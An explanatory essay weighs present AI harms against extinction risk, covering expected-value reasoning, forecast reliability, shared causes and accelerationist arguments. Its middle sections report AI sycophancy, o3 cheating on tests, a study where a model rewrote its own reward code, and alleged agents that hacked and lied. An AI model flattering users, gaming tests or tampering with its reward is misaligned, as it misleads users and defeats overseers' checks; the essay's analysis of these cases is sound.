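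How much a project would reduce the risk of a disaster can matter more than how likely the disaster is. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% but thinks the project would remove a thousandth of that risk expects it to save 9,840 lives. A pessimist who puts the risk at 20% but thinks the project would remove only a millionth of that risk expects it to save 1,640, so the sceptic has the better reason to fund it.

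Hardly anyone publishes estimates of how much safety projects reduce the risk, and some may increase it. Safety research can make AI more useful and speed up its development, and a badly designed law can push work to less careful companies. If a project has a 60% chance of removing a thousandth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding a thousandth, its expected benefit is one-fifth that of a project certain to remove a thousandth. An effort that slows AI down would also delay benefits such as new medicines, and a full calculation would have to subtract the loss from that delay.

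### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of AI extinction are speculation presented as measurement. Insurers can count past house fires and astronomers can calculate the path of an asteroid, but forecasters of AI extinction have no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

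A forecaster's record is little help in judging their estimates of rare events. A forecaster might give a 1% chance to events that really have a 0.01% chance. If 100 such events failed to happen, the forecaster could still reasonably defend the estimate, because a true 1% risk would produce the same result 37% of the time. About 300 would have to fail to happen before the estimate looked clearly too high by the usual statistical standard, and there is no such series of trials for extinction.

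Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement about the risk. The economist Ezra Karger says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that officials already rely on unstated forecasts when they hold hearings or write rules, and that stating these forecasts lets others see where the officials started. Molly Hickman, who works at Metaculus, replies directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that probabilities help hold forecasters to account and work well alongside other tools, such as scenario planning.

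Both replies are good reasons to ask experts for probabilities, but neither makes the answers accurate. A government that cannot trust an estimate of 10% has no more reason to trust one of 0.01%, and if it ignores the risk, it is treating the probability as zero.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes separating what experts know from what they don't. He imagines a six-sided die with three sides hidden. One visible side has a star and two are blank. The evidence supports a star on one side in six, which he calls Belief, but as many as four sides could have one, which he calls Plausibility. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the probability of rolling a star at one in three. The gap between one-sixth and four-sixths shows how much is unknown, which the single probability leaves out.

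Lohn shows that a 25% estimate for an AI catastrophe can reflect very different amounts of evidence. One expert may be 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't. Another may have almost no evidence, and be 0.1% certain that it will happen and 0.3% certain that it won't. The second expert's estimate is also 25%, but only because 0.1 is a quarter of the combined 0.4. The first estimate gives a government reason to act on the risk, while the second gives it reason to fund research. Lohn's method cannot supply the missing evidence, but asking experts how strong their evidence is on each side would take almost no effort.

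### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Expected values can also lead to absurd decisions. In a puzzle that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks a passer-by for money and promises to use magic powers to save an enormous number of lives in return. If the passer-by gives the promise a one-in-a-trillion chance and the stranger offers to save a quadrillion lives, the expected benefit is 1,000 lives. If the passer-by is more doubtful, the stranger can name a bigger number. Almost everyone thinks the passer-by should keep the money, so something must be wrong with always choosing the option with the highest expected value.

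The usual reply is that the risk from AI is not tiny. Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is about one in 830, and people buy insurance against less likely events. Counting only people now alive also limits the stakes to 8.2 billion lives, so nobody can make up for a weak argument by adding huge numbers of future people.

The same puzzle arises when judging a single project. If the risk of extinction is 1% and a project removes a millionth of that risk, it has a one in 100 million chance of preventing extinction. Voting in a national election can be reasonable even when the chance of deciding the result is similarly small. But analysts can estimate the effect of a vote from past elections. Nobody can tell a project that removes a millionth of the risk from one that removes none, so a very small effect multiplied by billions of lives is a weak reason to fund anything.

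Longtermists remove the limit on the stakes by counting future people, perhaps trillions of them. The philosopher David Thorstad disputed this arithmetic in a 2023 paper, *High Risk, Low Reward*. In his simplest model, the chance of extinction is the same in every century, *r*, and humanity can expect to survive another (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries. Removing all of the present century's risk raises that figure from four centuries to five if *r* is 20%, and from 99 to 100 if *r* is 1%. The gain is one century in both cases, so a high risk does not make preventing extinction more valuable in this model.

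Many longtermists answer that the present is unusually dangerous and that humanity will be much safer afterward, so surviving this century could lead to an extremely long future. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a lasting fall in risk is weak. His argument is strong against claims that any small reduction in extinction risk outweighs every present problem, but it does not affect the figure of 82 million, which includes no future people.

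### Injustice to people living now

Comparing harms by expected deaths ignores who suffers, who causes the harm and whether they had any right to cause it. If a company uses hiring software that rejects a woman because of her race, she has a complaint against the company. The company cannot answer that complaint by giving money to prevent extinction, just as a thief cannot answer a victim's complaint by giving to charity. On this view, some duties to identifiable people come before any calculation of the greatest good.

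This objection is right about the duties of companies and courts, but it is less decisive for a donor who has wronged nobody and is choosing between two ways to help. The people who might die in a catastrophe are also real, even though nobody can say in advance who they would be, and most of those who suffer discrimination would die in an extinction too. If a few companies impose a 1% risk of death on everyone without asking, that is arguably also an injustice.

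The probability still matters to someone who refuses to add up small harms to different people. Each person has a serious complaint against a 1% risk of being killed. A 0.001% risk is about the chance of dying while driving 800 miles on American roads, and few people would think avoiding it themselves was more important than protecting someone else from unfairly losing a job.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend the methods companies already use to handle different kinds of risk. They place each danger on a grid by likelihood and impact, tentatively rating extinction as unlikely but very high in impact, and bias as almost certain but lower in impact. The response to each, they argue, should be proportionate to the risk, much as a chemical company deals with this year's spills while preparing for changes that threaten its whole business.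 They acknowledge that some critics would reject the grid because choosing which dangers to measure is a political act. The grid can help people find where they disagree, but it does not establish how many unfair rejections by biased systems are as bad as a small chance of extinction.

### Where more effort helps most

Money can sometimes do more good when spent on a smaller problem, so effective altruists consider tractability and neglectedness as well as size. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve, and neglectedness is how little effort it already receives. Neglected problems are attractive because the first researchers can do the easiest and most useful work.

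AI safety is much less neglected than it was in 2017, as its funding has since grown about two-hundredfold. If every doubling of a field's budget achieves the same amount, each doubling halves the value of an extra dollar. On that assumption, an extra dollar now achieves roughly a two-hundredth of what it did in 2017. Progress in AI offsets some of this fall, because researchers can now experiment on capable systems that did not exist then.

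Work on present harms is more tractable because people can find out whether it succeeded. A campaigner can count how many nudification apps disappear after a ban, and an auditor can retest hiring software after its developer changes it. Someone working to prevent extinction may never learn whether the work made a difference.

Waiting for similar evidence about extinction could be fatal. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about AI causing extinction to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite the reply that people are already working to build more capable AI, so a better comparison would be moving to Mars without planning what to breathe. They add that safeguards may take longer to develop than dangerous systems, and that waiting for proof could mean acting too late.

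This is a strong argument for cheap preparations that governments can reverse, such as testing models and reporting accidents. It is weaker for expensive or permanent measures, because acting too early can also make mistakes hard to undo. The 2026 panel's median forecasts put most of this century's risk after 2030 even if progress is rapid, which leaves some time to learn. But if the systems that companies build in the next few years would lead to the disaster, most of the useful work has to happen before anyone can be sure it is necessary.

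### Facts and values

Much of the dispute over extinction is about facts. In the podcast arguments that Koçak and colleagues studied, an average of 40.1% of the root disagreements about existential risk concerned cause and effect, 25.7% forecasts, 19.0% present or past facts and only 11.1% values. Values played a larger part in arguments about whether AI companions are good for people, but there were too few arguments for the comparison to be conclusive.

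The study compared people who fear extinction with people who don't, rather than people who would put preventing extinction first with people who would put preventing discrimination first. Values probably play a larger part in the second disagreement. Those two groups could agree that the risk of extinction is 1% and still disagree about whether an injustice today has priority, whether people not yet born count equally, and whether it is acceptable to spend large sums on something that will probably make no difference.

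Evidence could still change many people's priorities. How likely a catastrophe is, how much a safety project reduces the risk and how much AI adds to the harm from fraud are all factual questions, though the first two are very hard to answer. If safety methods prove effective, people who favour work on present harms because they think nothing can be done about extinction should change their minds, but that finding gives no reason to do so to those who think wronged people have the first claim on help.

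## Do present harms and catastrophic risks have the same causes and remedies?

Donors and governments would have fewer hard choices if the same work reduced both present harms and the risk of catastrophe. People who want to reconcile the two camps often say that it does, but they can mean three different things, any of which can be true without the others. The two kinds of harm may have the same cause. Small harms may build up into a large one. Or one remedy may work against both, as a fire crew is useful at both house fires and car crashes.

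### From a thumbs-up to a delusion

The best candidate for a shared cause is the gap between what developers reward an AI system for and what they want from it. Flattery is one example of the harm this gap causes.

Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that people like. Paid raters choose the better of two answers, or users press a thumbs-up button. Developers want true and useful answers, but those aren't always the ones people like. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake to a correct one. The automated scorers that stand in for people during training also sometimes gave such answers higher scores. Rewarding these answers teaches the model to agree with users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

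OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, praise users' bad ideas and fuel their anger. The company withdrew the update within days. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the reward that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but users in trials liked it.

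Flattery is a nuisance to most people, but it can be dangerous to someone who is becoming paranoid. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine a user who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be kind, plausible and within the rules, but together they make it harder for the user to consider another explanation. Li, Jiang and Liu offer this as a hypothesis, and warn that a user's isolation may be the reason for turning to the chatbot rather than a result of using it.

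People who fear much stronger systems worry about the same gap. When o3 cheated on METR's tests, it earned a high score without doing the work, much as a model that flatters earns approval without giving a good answer. A rater who looks again can often spot flattery. But if a system is far more capable than its raters, they may be unable to tell a good plan from one that only looks good, and they would then reward plans for how good they look.

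In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learned minor forms of cheating would go on to more serious ones. They trained it on a series of artificial tasks that rewarded cheating, from flattering users' political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward. The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, though it had never been trained to do so. A model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 attempts. Training the model to stop flattering users made the tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

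The experiment is evidence that present harms and catastrophic risks share a cause and, in part, a remedy. However, the tampering was rare, the tasks were artificial, and the series included worse cheating than flattery, so the experiment does not show that flattery alone leads to anything more serious.

### What the states allege

In 2026 American states raised both present harms and catastrophic risks in the same lawsuits. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it. They say the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks.

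The states also accuse OpenAI of creating agents that hacked other companies, lied to people and wrote themselves new instructions, as Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports. Idaho's complaint alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the picture they give. It says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT. It is also reviewing misaligned models, and says it has found nothing close to the Hugging Face hack discovered in July. All the allegations may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, though the states doubt that the current version is safer. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages,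 so the eight lawsuits should not be counted as eight separate investigations.

The states blame both kinds of harm on a company that put profit before safety testing. This shared cause is different from the gap in training, because a developer with unlimited time for testing would still have to decide what to reward, and one that had solved that problem could still release a model too early. About a dozen private lawsuits make the states' charge more specific. Most allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early in May 2024 despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*. Internal documents could confirm or refute that allegation.

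Other state actions also combine the two concerns. The Iowa Attorney General's Office led 15 states, including six of the eight that sued in October, in asking OpenAI to pause the tests that had led to a hacking incident until it could run them in a controlled way. KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes California's November suit over what the state called deceptive safety claims and models that could endanger the public.

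Consumer protection law is therefore a possible shared remedy, because it forbids companies to mislead customers about safety, whatever the danger. It works best for harms that leave someone able to sue, which extinction would not. A court can punish a company after a suicide or a hack, and the threat of punishment may make the company more careful.

### How far the shared cause reaches

Scott Alexander made a broad version of the shared-cause argument in December 2022, after users had found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards. He wrote that people who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by AI should be on the same side, because the leading companies cannot control their systems. "Until we solve this, nobody is getting what they want," he concluded. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes the passage with approval.

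Alexander is right about harms that developers are trying to prevent. A company that could make its model refuse reliably would stop more fraudsters and more people seeking help with a weapon. But a nudification app does what its maker and user want, and so does a government's system for tracking dissidents. Better control would make those systems more useful to the people doing the harm.

Hiring discrimination only partly fits the argument. Developers probably did not intend their models to favour names associated with white people, so a method that made a model ignore names would help, but not if an employer tells the model to prefer graduates of a few expensive universities or is content with a biased result.

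### Can small harms add up to a collapse?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that present harms could build up into an existential catastrophe. She calls the usual scenario, in which a superintelligence abruptly destroys or cripples humanity, a decisive risk. In what she calls an accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken economies, governments and public trust until another shock causes a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

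Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals hack smart home devices, and surveillance has spread through democracies. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, distrust prevents governments from cooperating, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

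An attack on that scale would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the scenario does not separate the effect of the smaller harms from that of the attack. A clearer test would use a shock that a healthy society could survive, such as a week-long blackout in one country.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing the local outbreak of Covid-19 that disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could spread but not why it would be permanent, and most economies recovered from the pandemic. She also allows for a weaker version in which the build-up of harms is catastrophic but not existential, which is much easier to believe.

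How far harms build up depends on how fast people repair them. Suppose AI adds 10 units of damage to society each year, and institutions repair 20% of the existing damage each year. The total levels off at 50. If they repair only 8%, it rises towards 125. If society collapses at 100, it never collapses with 20% repair but does so in the twentieth year with 8%, although AI adds the same damage each year in both cases.

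Nobody has a unit for measuring this damage, a rate at which it is repaired, or a critical threshold. Kasirzadeh leaves the thresholds to later work and recommends computer simulations and better monitoring. Her diagram also includes temporary recoveries, so she could explain an improvement in public trust as easily as a decline. The hypothesis is not yet specific enough to test because it doesn't predict how much things should get worse, or by when.

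*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a narrower path in which AI becomes able to do most kinds of work, companies replace their workers, and people can no longer afford what they need to survive. Economists could check each step by measuring employment, wages and household incomes. AI has not yet had a large effect on employment, and the last step depends on whether governments share out the income that AI produces. But this path leaves out deepfakes, surveillance and discrimination, so it loses much of the connection to present harms that made the idea attractive.

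In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out how people resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 for rules limiting AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ. His objection is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose model includes partial recoveries, but he is right that she does not explain their causes. Resistance may not make society safer, though. Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself set off serious social conflict.

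Researchers can more easily test whether harm builds up in one person's life than whether it could make a civilisation collapse. They could randomly assign volunteers a more or less flattering assistant, follow them for several months and compare how willing they are to consider other views. Li and colleagues want studies that follow people over time and specify the harm in advance, because advice often changes people for the better. Evidence of harm would support stronger protections for users, but would show little about whether billions of such changes could bring down a society.

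### Would fixing human failings be enough?

Some critics think ordinary precautions against human error would also prevent an AI catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty and reconstruct it from remarks in the media. According to the critics, AI can threaten humanity only if people fail in some way, for example by designing it carelessly, trusting it too much, misusing it or regulating it badly. Reducing these failings would therefore reduce the threat, and there are already good reasons to reduce them. The critics therefore see little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeovers.

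The hacking incidents at Anthropic partly support this, because a routine configuration check could have prevented them. But the check would not have changed the models' willingness to attack real systems.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that every existential risk requires a human failing. Researchers working separately could each act sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender of the claim can reply that combining the results without enough thought is a failing. But if any disaster proves that somebody failed, the claim is true by definition and doesn't help identify what to fix.

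They also think people may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most. Some failings may be impossible to fix well enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, both leading experts, judge the danger so differently that at least one of them must be badly wrong. With superintelligence, humanity may get only one chance. The point about having only one chance assumes that superintelligence is dangerous, which the people making the argument often doubt.

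The argument's main mistake is the assumption that the best way to solve a problem people cause is to improve people. Most car crashes involve a driver's mistake, but seat belts save lives without making anyone drive better. Someone who accepts that human failings cause every AI risk can still want technical defences that work when people fail.

### Where the remedies conflict

Measures against one danger can make another worse. Who gains and who loses from these measures often does not match the division between the AI safety and AI ethics communities.

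When a developer releases a model openly, start-ups, universities and countries without a frontier developer can run AI without depending on an American company, and outside researchers can examine the model for bias. But anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot recall the copies. People have used open image models to make sexual deepfakes and pictures of child abuse. Restricting open release would therefore help the victims of a present harm as well as people at risk from an AI-designed virus, but researchers who look for discrimination would lose access.

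A government can supervise three developers more easily than three hundred. Kasirzadeh recommends centralised control for decisive risks, like the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and many separate monitoring bodies for accumulative ones. But in her 2040 scenario, the concentration of AI in a few companies makes inequality much worse. If central control kept smaller developers out, a remedy for decisive risk would add to accumulative risk. The surviving companies would gain customers and political influence, their customers would probably pay more, and workers would have fewer employers to choose from. Everyone would benefit if the arrangement prevented a catastrophe, but people would face these harms whether or not it did.

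Florida's demands on OpenAI conflict over how much the company should monitor its users. The state sued in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped users plan killings. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state also complains that the chatbot collects children's data without parental oversight. To catch someone planning a murder, a company has to examine private conversations, including children's.

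Even a very accurate detector would flag many innocent people. Suppose 100 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are planning an attack, and the detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 attackers and about 800,000 innocent users, or about 8,000 innocent users for every attacker. The monitoring would benefit potential victims but harm others, including people who ask about abuse, sexuality or politics and have reason to fear who might read the conversation. Research into slow harms raises a similar privacy problem, because someone must keep months of conversations to study how they changed a user.

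The conflict over regulators' time is the hardest to avoid. An inspector who spends a month testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon cannot spend that month on hiring software. If an agency puts its staff on frontier models, it slightly reduces a risk that everyone shares, but rejected job applicants lose and companies that sell biased software escape scrutiny. If it puts them on hiring software, those applicants gain, but frontier developers are left to check their own models. Sætra and Danaher suggest that regulatory attention may not be so scarce. Governments could hire more inspectors, but they would have to compete with AI companies for some of them.

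### Are the two communities natural allies?

Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mainly on the safety side, thinks people concerned with present harms and people concerned with catastrophic risks are allies. Both want developers to be cautious, and accelerationists play down the concerns of both. He admits other alliances exist. In a June 2023 public debate on whether AI poses an existential risk, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher who stresses present harms, argued together against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. Émile Torres groups safety researchers with accelerationists, an idea Häggström once found absurd. He now sees some support for it in company leaders who endorse safety while racing to build more powerful systems.

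Sætra and Danaher are less hopeful, seeing perhaps a slim chance that the harshest critics of existential-risk talk would cooperate with the other side, for example on audits of algorithms or bans on military AI. They quote Emily Bender, who has said that people worried about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms.

Häggström's case rests mostly on a common opponent, which gives people worried about either kind of harm a reason to support the same law but doesn't mean the law would reduce both. Independent testing before release probably does help with both, if the testers look for flattery as well as hacking and can delay a model that fails. Banning nudification apps and teaching a model not to deceive its developers may both be worth doing, but they aren't complementary, because the ban does almost nothing to prevent loss of control and the training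 does nothing for the women whose pictures the apps alter.

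## What do accelerationists and other optimists argue, and how well do the arguments hold?

Häggström hopes that people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe will unite against the accelerationists. Accelerationists think both groups do more damage than the technology those groups want to restrain.

The accelerationists' best-known slogan began partly as a joke. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, someone using the name Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism" on Twitter in May 2022. In the 2023 conversation *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Jezos said he and his friends had wanted to "troll" effective altruism, which was popular at the time. In December 2023, *Forbes* revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and since founded a chip company, Extropic.

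### From physics to politics

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a serious doctrine. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation". Free energy is energy that can do work, such as the energy in sunlight or petrol. England argued that matter with a steady supply of free energy can, under some conditions, rearrange itself into forms that absorb more of that energy and release it as heat.

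Verdon and his pseudonymous co-author build on this. They argue that living things capture free energy, capture more of it by copying themselves, and use intelligence to find it. In their view, companies and states are larger organisms made of people, and markets move resources towards the ones that use them best, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence. They conclude that people should help this process along, because doing so follows the "will of the universe".

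The physics is weaker than they make it sound. They write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. The exponential comes from a theorem that compares a process with the same process running backwards. If a process raises entropy, a measure of how far energy has spread out, by an amount ΔS, it is e<sup>ΔS/k</sup> times as likely as its reverse, where k is a constant of nature. This is why a dropped cup shatters but never reassembles itself. The theorem does not compare two different futures, so it can't show that the one that uses more energy is more likely.

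Even a law that favoured energy use would not particularly favour intelligence. The sun turns far more energy into heat than humanity does, and a nuclear war would burn forests and cities much faster than they burn in peacetime. The authors avoid this conclusion by saying that civilisation should convert energy into "utility". But utility isn't a physical quantity, so here they are relying on their own values.

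Even if every step of the argument were correct, a tendency in nature would not show what anyone ought to do. A reader's comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* gives the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back. According to a contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, supporters who hear this objection tend to reply that fighting the universe is pointless because people will lose. But every patient eventually dies, and the years that treatment adds are still worth having. An inevitable outcome would also not need a movement to bring it about.

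The notes use a result from biology to argue against regulation. Ronald Fisher showed that the more the members of a population differ in fitness, the faster natural selection raises the average. The notes conclude that rules slow progress by making companies and technologies more alike. This is a reasonable argument about restaurants, because bad ones close while good ones carry on. It fails for an accident that kills everyone, because selection works only if some members of the population survive.

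### Replacement or abundance?

Accelerationists disagree about whether the future they want must include people. The e/acc notes declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Verdon calls himself a post-humanist who thinks intelligence must leave biology behind to spread to the stars. He and bayeslord compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the Earth. They add that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared its successors. That is true, but it gave those ancestors no reason to welcome being replaced.

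Supporters read this in milder ways. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* says that minds will eventually have to leave biology, but that humans should expand into the solar system first, during this century. In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a defender of Verdon calls it a smear to suggest that Verdon would accept an AI that murdered everyone, because he values consciousness and thinks a world with less of it would be worse. This is only partly reassuring, because a world full of conscious machines but without people could contain more consciousness than the present one. The notes also claim, without evidence, that conscious intelligence would outcompete unconscious intelligence.

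Marc Andreessen wants abundance for people. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) lists Verdon and bayeslord first among his "patron saints", but he insists that machines work for humans. He wants AI and cheap energy to drive prices down until physical goods cost as little as pencils, and he thinks the human population could easily reach 50 billion. He writes that people will always be the masters of technology. Proponents of the misalignment argument dispute this claim, and the manifesto supports it only with past experience.

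Andreessen also makes an economic argument for trusting developers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their innovations create, and the rest goes to everyone else. Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". But a company that caused a catastrophe would likewise bear only a tiny part of the damage, so its owners have too little reason to prevent one. Nordhaus's figure is also an average over many ordinary innovations, so it can't be used to estimate how bad the worst one might be.

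### Old panics, early rules and rivals

Most of Andreessen's case needs no physics, and people who have never heard of dissipative adaptation make the same arguments.

One argument is that people have panicked about new technology before and been wrong. Marc Andreessen's list of "patron saints" includes an account that collects old newspaper scares about inventions that now seem harmless. These false alarms are a good reason to doubt vague warnings, but they are a biased sample, because nobody calls a warning a panic after it proves right. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in fridges and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase them out in 1987, and the warning is now considered a triumph of science.

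The record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose humanity has introduced 100 technologies as important as electricity and survived them all. At the usual 95% confidence level, this rules out only an average extinction risk above about 3% per technology. Even that limit is too favorable to the optimists, because people can only observe a record in which humanity survived.

Andreessen thinks early rules do terrible harm, and his main example is nuclear power. He says it stopped spreading because of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should restrain a technology before anyone has proved it dangerous. He is wrong that opponents of nuclear power invented the principle, which historians usually trace to West German air pollution policy in the early 1970s. But restricting nuclear power has caused deaths. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha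 estimated that Germany's closure of its reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution by the coal plants that replaced them.

Waiting to regulate also causes problems, as David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, regulators don't know enough to write good rules. By the time they do, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive. The nuclear example therefore supports rules that are easy to reverse, such as a duty to report accidents, over bans, long licensing procedures or no rules at all.

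Accelerationists also see decentralised power as protection. Verdon and bayeslord argue that central control fails if the people at the top are corrupt, and that officials can never know enough to steer a complex society. Many of their allies conclude that a world with thousands of powerful AI systems, owned by different people, would be safer than a world where a single government or company controlled the best system.

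How well decentralisation protects people depends on whether defence can keep up with attack. Thousands of spam filters can protect against thousands of spammers, but decentralisation is poor protection against weapons that need only one user. If a thousand groups each have an independent 0.1% chance per year of using AI to release a deadly virus, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. A single owner might be much less likely to release one, but an owner with no rivals could become a tyrant whom nobody could remove. Decentralisation is good protection against such tyranny, but faster development doesn't guarantee decentralisation as long as the best models cost so much to train that only a few companies can afford them.

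Some accelerationists argue that if democracies slow down, China will take the lead in AI. Andreessen writes that technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals", and in another 2023 essay he called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all. This is a strong objection to one country stopping alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that both countries can check, or to using part of a lead for safety work. A country six months ahead could use three of those months for testing and still be ahead. Being first also protects nobody if the resulting system can't be controlled.

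### How many lives does a year's delay cost?

Andreessen's most serious argument is that slowing AI down kills people who would otherwise have been cured, which he calls "a form of murder". The number of deaths a delay could cause deserves attention even from people who dislike his rhetoric.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number, delaying it for a year would result in 30 million more deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would prevent as many expected deaths as it causes if it lowered the chance of extinction by 30 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.37 percentage points. The table shows the results for different benefits from AI and different reductions in risk from a one-year delay. A minus sign means the delay causes more deaths than it prevents.

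| Deaths AI would prevent each year | Break-even cut in extinction risk | Result if risk falls by 0.01 points | Result if risk falls by 0.1 points | Result if risk falls by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million (half) | 0.37 points | −29 million | −22 million | +52 million |
| 6 million (a tenth) | 0.073 points | −5.2 million | +2.2 million | +76 million |
| 600,000 (a hundredth) | 0.0073 points | +0.2 million | +7.6 million | +81 million |

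The case for delay therefore depends heavily on how large someone thinks the total risk is. The sceptical forecasters in the 2023 exercise put it at 0.12%. If they also expected AI to halve deaths, they should oppose a year's delay even if the delay removed the whole risk. The concerned forecasters put the risk at 20%, so on the same assumption a delay would only have to remove about a fiftieth of it to be worthwhile.

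Counting deaths gives the death of an 85-year-old the same weight as the death of a child. Suppose instead that each person AI saved from disease gained ten years, while each victim of an extinction lost forty. Even if AI would halve deaths, a delay would then be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by only about 0.09 percentage points. If AI could stop ageing, this adjustment would not apply, because everyone would stand to lose the same very long life.

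Accelerationists assume that delaying the most powerful models by a year would delay cures by a year. But new drugs would still need trials, and companies could keep using smaller, specialised systems in medicine during a pause. Supporters of a pause assume that somebody would use the year well. If safety researchers learned nothing, or if a less careful developer caught up, the delay would cause deaths without making AI safer.

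Halving the world's deaths would also take AI far beyond anything that exists now. People who expect such systems soon can't easily dismiss the danger by saying AI will remain a modest tool. If preventing a cure is murder, then adding to the risk that everyone dies is murder too. Speeding up AI in a way that raised that risk by one percentage point would kill 82 million people on average.

### Bostrom's operation

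Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to spread fear of superintelligence, has since argued for speed more carefully than any accelerationist. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

In his simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

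The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He allows for such caution in later versions, which recommend waiting longer.

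Those versions also replace the choice between now and never with a choice of when to launch, and safety research reduces the risk over time. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the benefit of the lower risk exceeds the loss to people who die before the launch. Bostrom finds that the best delay is less than ten years in most cases. An early launch makes more sense if safety progress is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk, or very fast, because a short wait is enough.

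But Bostrom's timing models give everyone the same chance of dying before the launch, about one in 40 each year. That fits a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, but it implies about 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. The difference matters most for short delays. Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting would then lower the risk by two percentage points. At Bostrom's death rate, it would also lower the average person's chance of benefiting by about two points, because 2.5% of people would die and 80% of them would have benefited. The best delay would be about eight months.

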